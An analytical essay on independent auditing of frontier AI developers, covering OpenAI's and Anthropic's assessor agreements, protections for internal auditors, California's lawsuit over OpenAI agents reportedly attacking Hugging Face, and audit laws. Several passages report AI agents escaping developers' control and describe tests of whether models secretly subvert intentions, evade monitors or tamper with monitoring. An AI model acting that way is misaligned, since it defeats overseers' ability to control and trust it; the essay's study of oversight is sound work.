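The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Someone could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, and a company could enforce such a rule selectively against people it found troublesome. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what each person shared, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same. Neither side has published enough to settle this.

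The effect on future audits depends less on who is right. An engineer who sees that METR's main contact has lost his job, with no explanation of which message broke the rules, will probably answer an assessor's questions more cautiously, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal. That would lower *d*, because assessors rely on staff to tell them where to look. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an assessor, without discussing anyone's case.

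### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study aspects of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) or the safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on their task. The table combines terms from ITPro, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes in another post on thezvi.

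| Assessor | Task | Length | Access | Contact with staff | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Pre-approved staff; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
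| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected released and unreleased models, tests and results, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
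| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing what happens inside a model | Unclear | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings |

Apollo's work is the closest to an audit of safety claims. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo says it will also list the questions it could not assess.

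METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems. A single training run, even the largest, may not contain the most important incidents. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

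Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, since its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Under the Yellow Book, the prospect of a sale could create a self-interest threat, and helping to fix a training run could create a self-review threat if Goodfire later judged that run. Neither threat would make Goodfire's technical work less useful, but both are reasons not to count it as a fourth independent audit.

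### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo can publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding without OpenAI's attestation. If the records for that weekend were missing or ambiguous, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said.

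Such a rule is sensible because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened or heard about it secondhand, and a careful auditor would want more evidence before publishing. But the rule gives OpenAI the most power when staff testimony is the only evidence. In the review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR interviewed an employee to check the company's answers. Under Apollo's rule, OpenAI's answer can determine whether the public hears what an employee said.

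OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody talked. If only a few pre-approved people knew about the monitor, OpenAI might guess who it was. Employees not on the approved list have even less privacy, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them. After the October dismissals, some employees may not approach Apollo at all. One advantage of the approved list is that staff on it know they are allowed to talk.

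A refusal to attest is hard to interpret. OpenAI might refuse because the statement is false, because it is embarrassing, or because checking it would take too long. Apollo could make refusals more informative by reporting how many attestations it requested and how many it received. A reader might assume that one refusal out of 20 was an employee's mistake, but would have good reason to worry about what was missing if OpenAI refused 15.

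### Did OpenAI keep its September pledge?

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced a similar plan earlier that day.

Critics argue the November terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An ordinary employee can ask colleagues on other teams questions without prior approval and learn from Slack what people are worried about. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

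The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary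 White House accord on AI, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The critics are right about the pledge as Altman worded it, because even a generous reading of "employee-like" would include talking to colleagues without asking first. But narrow access can still be useful. Two escorted researchers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks, and a team of six with four months to examine four claims may find more than a team with unrestricted access but no clear question. The main drawback is that OpenAI had to agree to each question beforehand, so the assessors may miss a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract.

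### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

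METR works for the public at two companies on very different terms. At Anthropic, it can examine the company's practices, while its first task at OpenAI covers one training run. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That should raise *d*, provided employees believe they will not suffer for sharing information.

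CNA describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, but UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, describes them as categories that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. The difference matters because an assessor can base its conclusions on information it cannot publish, but may reach the wrong conclusion if it never sees that information.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

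SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Claims about biological-weapons thresholds, like the one in the hypothetical audit, therefore get the weakest publication terms. Anthropic has a good reason to check the text before publication, because biological details can be dangerous. But a redaction rule would let it remove those details without giving it the power to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

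METR's better terms went beyond Anthropic's opening position. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator with METR's reputation can probably negotiate terms that a smaller one could not.

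Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or let their contract expire.

METR has published work on Anthropic since the pledge, but none of it is clearly a product of the embedded team. It released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October and the other on 5 November, and had reviewed earlier risk reports before the new agreement. It also published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

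A developer can let an evaluator reach its own conclusions and still withhold evidence from readers, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reported no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this and had changed its understanding several times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in thezvi, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot judge whether METR should have been less confident.

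METR acknowledged that the report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in their report.

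Anthropic's new agreement allows redactions only in narrow categories, so it might have left more of the evidence on research speed visible. The three categories named in press reports do not obviously include information about what makes research faster, but there may be others. If one of them covers anything that could help a competitor, Anthropic could make many of the same redactions again, although METR could then dispute them in public.

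## Could a company's own auditor be given an inspector general's protections?

An outside assessor's access to an AI company ends when its contract does. Internal auditors stay longer, but the company can dismiss them. A federal inspector general also works inside the audited organisation, but has legal protection against the people under audit. A developer could try to protect its chief audit executive in the same way.

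A board could adopt most of the rules quickly and drop them just as quickly. An agency head can violate the Inspector General Act but cannot repeal it. How well each protection would work in a company therefore depends largely on who could override it.

### The protections one by one

A developer could promise to remove its chief audit executive only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and only after giving the board 30 days' notice and written reasons. The chief executive could then not quietly fire the auditor over an unwelcome report. But the board could still agree to the dismissal, and Gomez and colleagues repeat Schuett's worry that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Requiring a unanimous board vote would help, because a single director could then block the dismissal. The board that oversees the US Capitol Police can remove its inspector general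 only by unanimous vote, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Managers can also sideline an auditor without firing them. Congress dealt with this in 2022 by limiting agencies' power to put an inspector general on leave and restricting who could fill a vacancy temporarily. A developer without similar rules could put the auditor on paid leave before a major release and let a product manager run the audit team.

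If the company fired the auditor in breach of contract, a US court would be more likely to award the auditor money than to make the company rehire them. A few years of an auditor's salary would cost the company much less than a delayed release, so the contract would protect the auditor's income better than it would protect the audit.

The audit committee could set the team's budget for both money and computing time, and publish the amount the auditor requested beside the amount granted. Even if the auditor had a generous quota, management could still hold up its experiments by queuing them for weeks behind a training run.

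Control over hiring would stop managers from filling the team with allies, as long as the audit committee also controlled promotions and share grants. The team would also need its own lawyer, because a company's general counsel represents the company and might well advise an auditor against taking a finding to a regulator. Congress gave inspectors general access to independent counsel in 2008.

Access to records includes the freedom to choose which records to request. An agency head usually can't stop an inspector general's audit, whereas a company's board approves its auditors' plan for the coming year and could leave out an awkward subject. Engineers who manage file permissions can also obstruct an audit, and lawyers can claim that documents are privileged. The inspector general for the US intelligence agencies must certify in each half-yearly report whether the office had "full and direct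 access to all information" relevant to its work. A developer's auditor could publish the same certification, so that readers would know to ask why if it were missing one year.

Congress's role as a second recipient of reports is harder to reproduce. An audit committee is outside management, but its members are still directors of the company, and publishing a serious fault may hurt the shareholders they represent. A company could instead make a promise to a public authority, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general as part of its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI could not simply abolish that committee after a disagreement. But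 the agreement was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a committee like this does not guarantee safe testing.

Most inspectors general must post an audit online within three days of giving the final version to the agency head, and must list old recommendations that the agency has not carried out. A developer could let its auditor publish on the same terms, and management could add comments but not change the text. The company's lawyers would be the most likely to override this rule, since they could call almost any detail a trade secret.

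The last protection is an inspector general's duty to report suspected federal crimes to the Attorney General. A company auditor usually has a duty of confidentiality instead. A duty to report would help a nervous auditor, who could tell colleagues that the law required the report. A company could waive confidentiality in the auditor's contract, but only a legislature could impose a duty that the company couldn't later withdraw.

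### Audit committees and monitors

US-listed companies already have several of these protections for audits of their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. The committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential way to complain about accounting or auditing. A developer could extend the committee's job to safety claims, although directors with financial expertise may struggle to judge a test for biological weapons risk.

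Outside auditors also have a duty to refer under US securities law. If an auditor finds an illegal act that materially affects a listed company's accounts, and the company fails to correct it, the auditor must report to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC the report by the end of the next business day, even if the auditor resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what the report says.

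This is a better model for AI than the audit committee, because it gives the company a chance to act first and does not depend only on the auditor's courage. But accountants have long experience deciding which errors are material. A legislature writing a similar rule for safety claims would have to say how serious a flaw in an evaluation must be before the auditor has to report it.

Compliance monitors have even stronger protection. A monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company is carrying out reforms after a court judgment or a settlement. The company pays the monitor but can't dismiss them on its own. Judges appoint some monitors, and others work under settlements with prosecutors.

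Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, has done this job at a technology company. In October 2013, a federal judge appointed him to monitor Apple after finding that it had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. As inspector general, Bromwich had led the office that wrote the 1997 report on the FBI Laboratory. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and to his requests to interview senior executives, and asked the courts to remove him.

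An appeals court left Bromwich in place but relied on a narrow reading of his job that the government had accepted. He could assess Apple's antitrust policies and training, but not investigate whether its staff were obeying the law. A company that can't remove an auditor may well try to narrow the audit's scope instead. If a judge ever appoints a monitor for an AI developer, the judge should specify in the order whether the monitor may test the models and read the original results.

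Monitors also don't necessarily report to the public. In 2017, another appeals court panel kept secret a monitor's report on controls against money laundering at the bank HSBC. A judge or prosecutor may learn a great deal from a report that customers never see.

### Where an auditor could take a finding

An internal auditor at a US developer can currently report concerns to several recipients outside the company. The table lists their main powers and the protection for an employee who goes to them.

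| Recipient | What it could act on | Main powers | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | False or misleading claims about catastrophic risk; unfair or fraudulent business practices | Subpoenas and lawsuits; penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | SB 53 for staff who work on critical safety risks; general state law for employees who report lawbreaking |
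| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Demands for information, tests of the model, orders to restrict or withdraw it, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower rules, through each member state's law |
| Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive claims to customers | Demands for documents, lawsuits and settlements | SB 53, which also covers reports to federal authorities |
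| SEC | Misleading claims to investors | Subpoenas, lawsuits and penalties | The Dodd-Frank Act, for people who report to the SEC |

California offers the most direct route. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53, passed in 2025, the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model will help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

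SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include an internal safety auditor. To be protected when they report a concern, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The law does not protect an outside assessor who is not the developer's employee. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update their directors on those reports at least every three months.

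Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a separate channel. A disputed test result would rarely count as such an incident, so the auditor should normally go to the attorney general. People without a protected role can write to the attorney general too. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) invites information from anyone about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. An internal auditor could support such a claim by pointing to the test files, whereas an outside group has to rely largely on what the company publishes.

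The EU AI Office has explicit power to evaluate models itself, which would be useful when the dispute is about a test. But its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, and an auditor working in San Francisco might struggle to use a European country's law against an American employer.

The SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, but it usually excludes internal auditors unless they have first reported the problem inside the company and waited 120 days. It makes exceptions, for example when an auditor reports sooner to prevent substantial harm to investors. The rule discourages auditors from holding back findings to earn a reward. However, 120 days is a long wait in AI, because a developer could release another major model in that time.

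Politics could also weaken these routes. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The accord he and six technology executives signed in September 2026 does not replace such laws, because it is voluntary and gives an auditor no enforceable rule to cite.

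### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November. He moved much faster than the inspector general did in reviewing aducanumab.

The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That penalty is small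 unless the state proves a great many violations, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson lists the technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The case still rested on allegations in the week after the filing. On 22 November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations, and no court ruling.

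The dispute over evidence is most relevant to an auditor. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

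If the state's account is right, even a subpoena can produce little when investigators don't know which records exist. An internal auditor could tell them which test to ask about and where the company keeps the results. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Employees who fear for their jobs may stay quiet even where the law protects them.

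### A disputed evaluation

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. The internal auditor discovers that the test software cut off every answer after 2,000 words and scored the unfinished answers as unhelpful. The longest answers may have been the most dangerous. The head of research insists that the missing text would not have changed the result and refuses to rerun the test.

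The auditor writes in the draft that the test cannot support the claim, but in the version that reaches the board, the test only "has some limitations". The auditor objects, the audit committee sides with management, and the company publishes its claim. The auditor then takes the unfinished transcripts and both versions of the report to the attorney general.

The transcripts show the possible fault, and the edit shows that management knew about it before publishing. That would make it harder for the company to argue that its claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general would still need an expert to rerun the test with complete answers, because the head of research might be right.

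The earlier formula can include this route. With *d*, *r* and *s* as before, *rs* is the chance that a fault the auditor has found reaches publication. Let *f* be the chance that someone refers a suppressed finding and the recipient acts on it, so that the fault becomes public. The chance that the fault surfaces is then

*d* × [*rs* + (1 − *rs*)*f*].

Suppose that *d* is 0.7, *rs* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2 (all invented values) for the insider whose report the developer edits. Referral then raises the chance that the fault surfaces from 0.21 to 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.31. That is slightly better than the candid outsider's 0.285, and the insider would do better than the outsider for any *f* above about 0.15.

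Even an *f* of 0.2 may be optimistic. *f* is 0.2 if auditors refer half of their suppressed findings, the recipient takes up 80% of those, and half of the resulting cases make the fault public. It would quickly fall if the prosecutor were understaffed or auditors were afraid to refer findings.

The formula also treats all suppressed findings alike. In the original example, the auditor kept quiet about 50 of every 100 faults found, and the developer's edits removed another 20. An auditor who is afraid to put a fault in a report is unlikely to take it to the attorney general. If each of the 20 edited findings had a one-in-five chance of surfacing through referral and the other 50 had none, the total would rise from 0.21 to 0.24. Colleagues who knew about the other 50 might refer some of them, which is a reason to protect them as well as the chief auditor.

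Referral can't raise the chance that the fault surfaces above *d*, however well it works. If *f* were 1, the part in brackets would be *rs* + 1 − *rs*, which equals 1, and the chance would be exactly *d*. The auditor would then expose all the faults they found but no others.

This limit matters most when auditor and developer share tools. If the model that sorts the transcripts fails to recognize some kinds of fault, the worst transcripts may never reach a human reader, leaving no finding for management to dispute or edit, or for the auditor to refer. If shared tools reduced *d* from 0.7 to below about 0.48, fewer faults would surface with referral than surfaced without it when *d* was 0.7.

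### Deterrence and better access

A defender of referral could fairly object that this calculation holds *d* and *rs* fixed. A manager who expects the attorney general to see both versions of a report may leave the finding in, which raises *rs*, or may fix the test, since rerunning it is easier than explaining it to a prosecutor. The table shows how much such changes could matter, again with invented numbers.

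| Situation | *d* | *rs* | *f* | Chance a fault surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Referral, with no change in behaviour | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Referral deters some editing | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| Referral deters editing, but staff tell the auditor less | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Referral, with better access and staffing | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

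In the third row, deterrence matters as much as the referrals. It would also be hard to observe, because an auditor whose threat of referral works seldom has to make one. A year without referrals could mean that managers had stopped editing reports or that the auditor was too scared to act.

Staff may also respond by putting less in writing, or by asking a lawyer to commission any test that might go badly. The fourth row shows how that could cancel most of the benefit. There is no direct evidence from AI companies about which reaction would be stronger. A developer could reduce the risk by requiring staff to register each test before running it, so the auditor would notice a missing result.

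A stronger argument for protected insiders is what they can find. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI need to involve the company before they talk to anyone outside an approved list, while an internal auditor with full access could approach an engineer directly. The auditor would also be there when a team changed a test, instead of reading about it months later. All the protections except referral can raise *d*, because they give the auditor money, specialists and records that managers might otherwise withhold.

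An inspector general's protections help only if the auditor uses them to look for problems that the developer's own tools could miss. In the biological-weapons audit, for example, the auditor could hire a few microbiologists to read a random sample of the transcripts that the developer's model had marked harmless.

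## Can someone other than the developer choose, pay and protect the auditor?

A company can give its internal auditor many of an inspector general's protections, but it can also take them back. An auditor would be safer if someone else held the five powers that a developer can use against it: choosing the auditor, paying it, setting the audit's scope, controlling publication, and dismissing the auditor. Most reform proposals take only some of these powers away from the developer.

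### Who pays evaluators now

Organisations that assess AI systems generally get their money from both philanthropy and the leading developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models.

METR can't pay salaries with computing credits, so it would survive if a developer withdrew the credits. But its staff could not have analysed the Hugging Face transcripts without them. Even if an auditor refuses a developer's money, the developer keeps the other four powers. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to invite METR, negotiated what it could examine and publish, and can let its contracts lapse.

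Donations may introduce a different bias. Donors to an AI safety evaluator probably worry about AI already, and might be less willing to renew a grant if the evaluator kept reporting that the risks were low. That pressure would tend to produce false alarms rather than missed faults.

Evaluators that charge developers have a more familiar problem, which is dependence on a big client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. The Future of Life Institute's index grades only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve other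 kinds of customer.

The supply of auditors is small too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. A developer that falls out with one evaluator has few others to turn to, which gives a well-known evaluator some bargaining power. But the evaluator would also lose access to a large part of the industry it studies.

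### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal ties its independence rules to how much an audit is supposed to prove. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust. The costs in the table are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
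| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some private documents, written statements from the company | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
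| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision they ask about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors could report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but they would be relying on the company's word that this was the system it meant to release. At level 2, they would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for signs that the company had reported only favourable results. At level 3, they could examine everything, but would assume that their monitoring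 tools worked as intended. At level 4, they would assume that a rich and determined company was trying to cheat them.

The independence rules get stricter with each level. Level 1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, a range of clients for the auditor, and disclosure of the contract terms. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

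When Brundage and colleagues wrote this scheme, levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, so it allowed developers to pay for every audit that was then possible. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying, but they recommend no particular one because there is little evidence about which would work. The Gujarat trial is one of the few direct tests, and it changed several other things along with payment.

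The proposed rules on share ownership are meant to avoid excluding most of the people who understand the subject. Many experts own shares in an AI company, often because they used to work there. The lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company being audited and should disclose any indirect one, such as shares held through an investment fund. Other members of the team may own shares but should disclose them. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

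Brundage and colleagues note that a company could get around this by having a lead auditor with no shares sign a report that a conflicted subcontractor wrote. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. Former employees of private companies pose a practical problem too, because they may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

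Evaluators have started to adopt some of these rules themselves. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment should not depend on an audit's results. Brundage and colleagues support the payment rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor with a fixed fee may still hope for another contract. The standard is also voluntary, so it doesn't bind evaluators that haven't signed up to it.

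They therefore also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US-listed companies. This nonprofit could punish poor work, for example by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. Developers would not control it, but its standards would need final approval from whichever government was in power.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois turned part of this programme into law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that from 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they comply with the Act and to assess their internal controls. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham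 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such audit requirement in the United States.

The Act addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may pay the auditor only if the fee doesn't depend on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) adds that the auditor has a right of access. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and can presumably choose a different one the following year.

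The legislature took more control over the audit's scope. An auditor under the Act must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The developer can't negotiate to exclude an awkward subject that the Act covers, whereas OpenAI could when it agreed terms with outside assessors.

However, the audit mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises. Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and what it will do when a model crosses them. In the invented case of the test software that cut off long answers, an auditor could find that the developer had run every test it promised. A good auditor might criticise the test anyway, but a less ambitious one could truthfully report that the developer had complied, even though its safety claim was false.

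The developer still partly controls publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The deadline limits how long a developer can delay bad news, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a redaction was justified. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR did tell readers this.

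A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost, and is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the Act covers. A developer might pay the penalty to avoid an embarrassing report, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general would also embarrass it.

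The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has similar terms but no penalty. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. A company that disliked its external auditor's findings could hire another auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law.

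### Licensed auditors

The government could also license private auditors and let developers choose among them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, calls such auditors independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and the auditors would work out how to measure them. A developer that volunteered for certification would get partial protection from lawsuits. An auditor whose clients failed to meet the government's standards could lose its licence.

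The proposal has advantages. Private auditors could keep up with testing methods, which change faster than legislatures can rewrite a law, and could hire specialists whom a government department might struggle to recruit. Several auditors would use different methods, so one might find a fault that another missed. Freedman also hopes to separate the technical facts from the political decisions about what to do with them.

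California has enacted a cautious version of state-selected auditing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups on standards and criteria, and each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The official summary of the final law mentions no duty for developers to hire an auditor.

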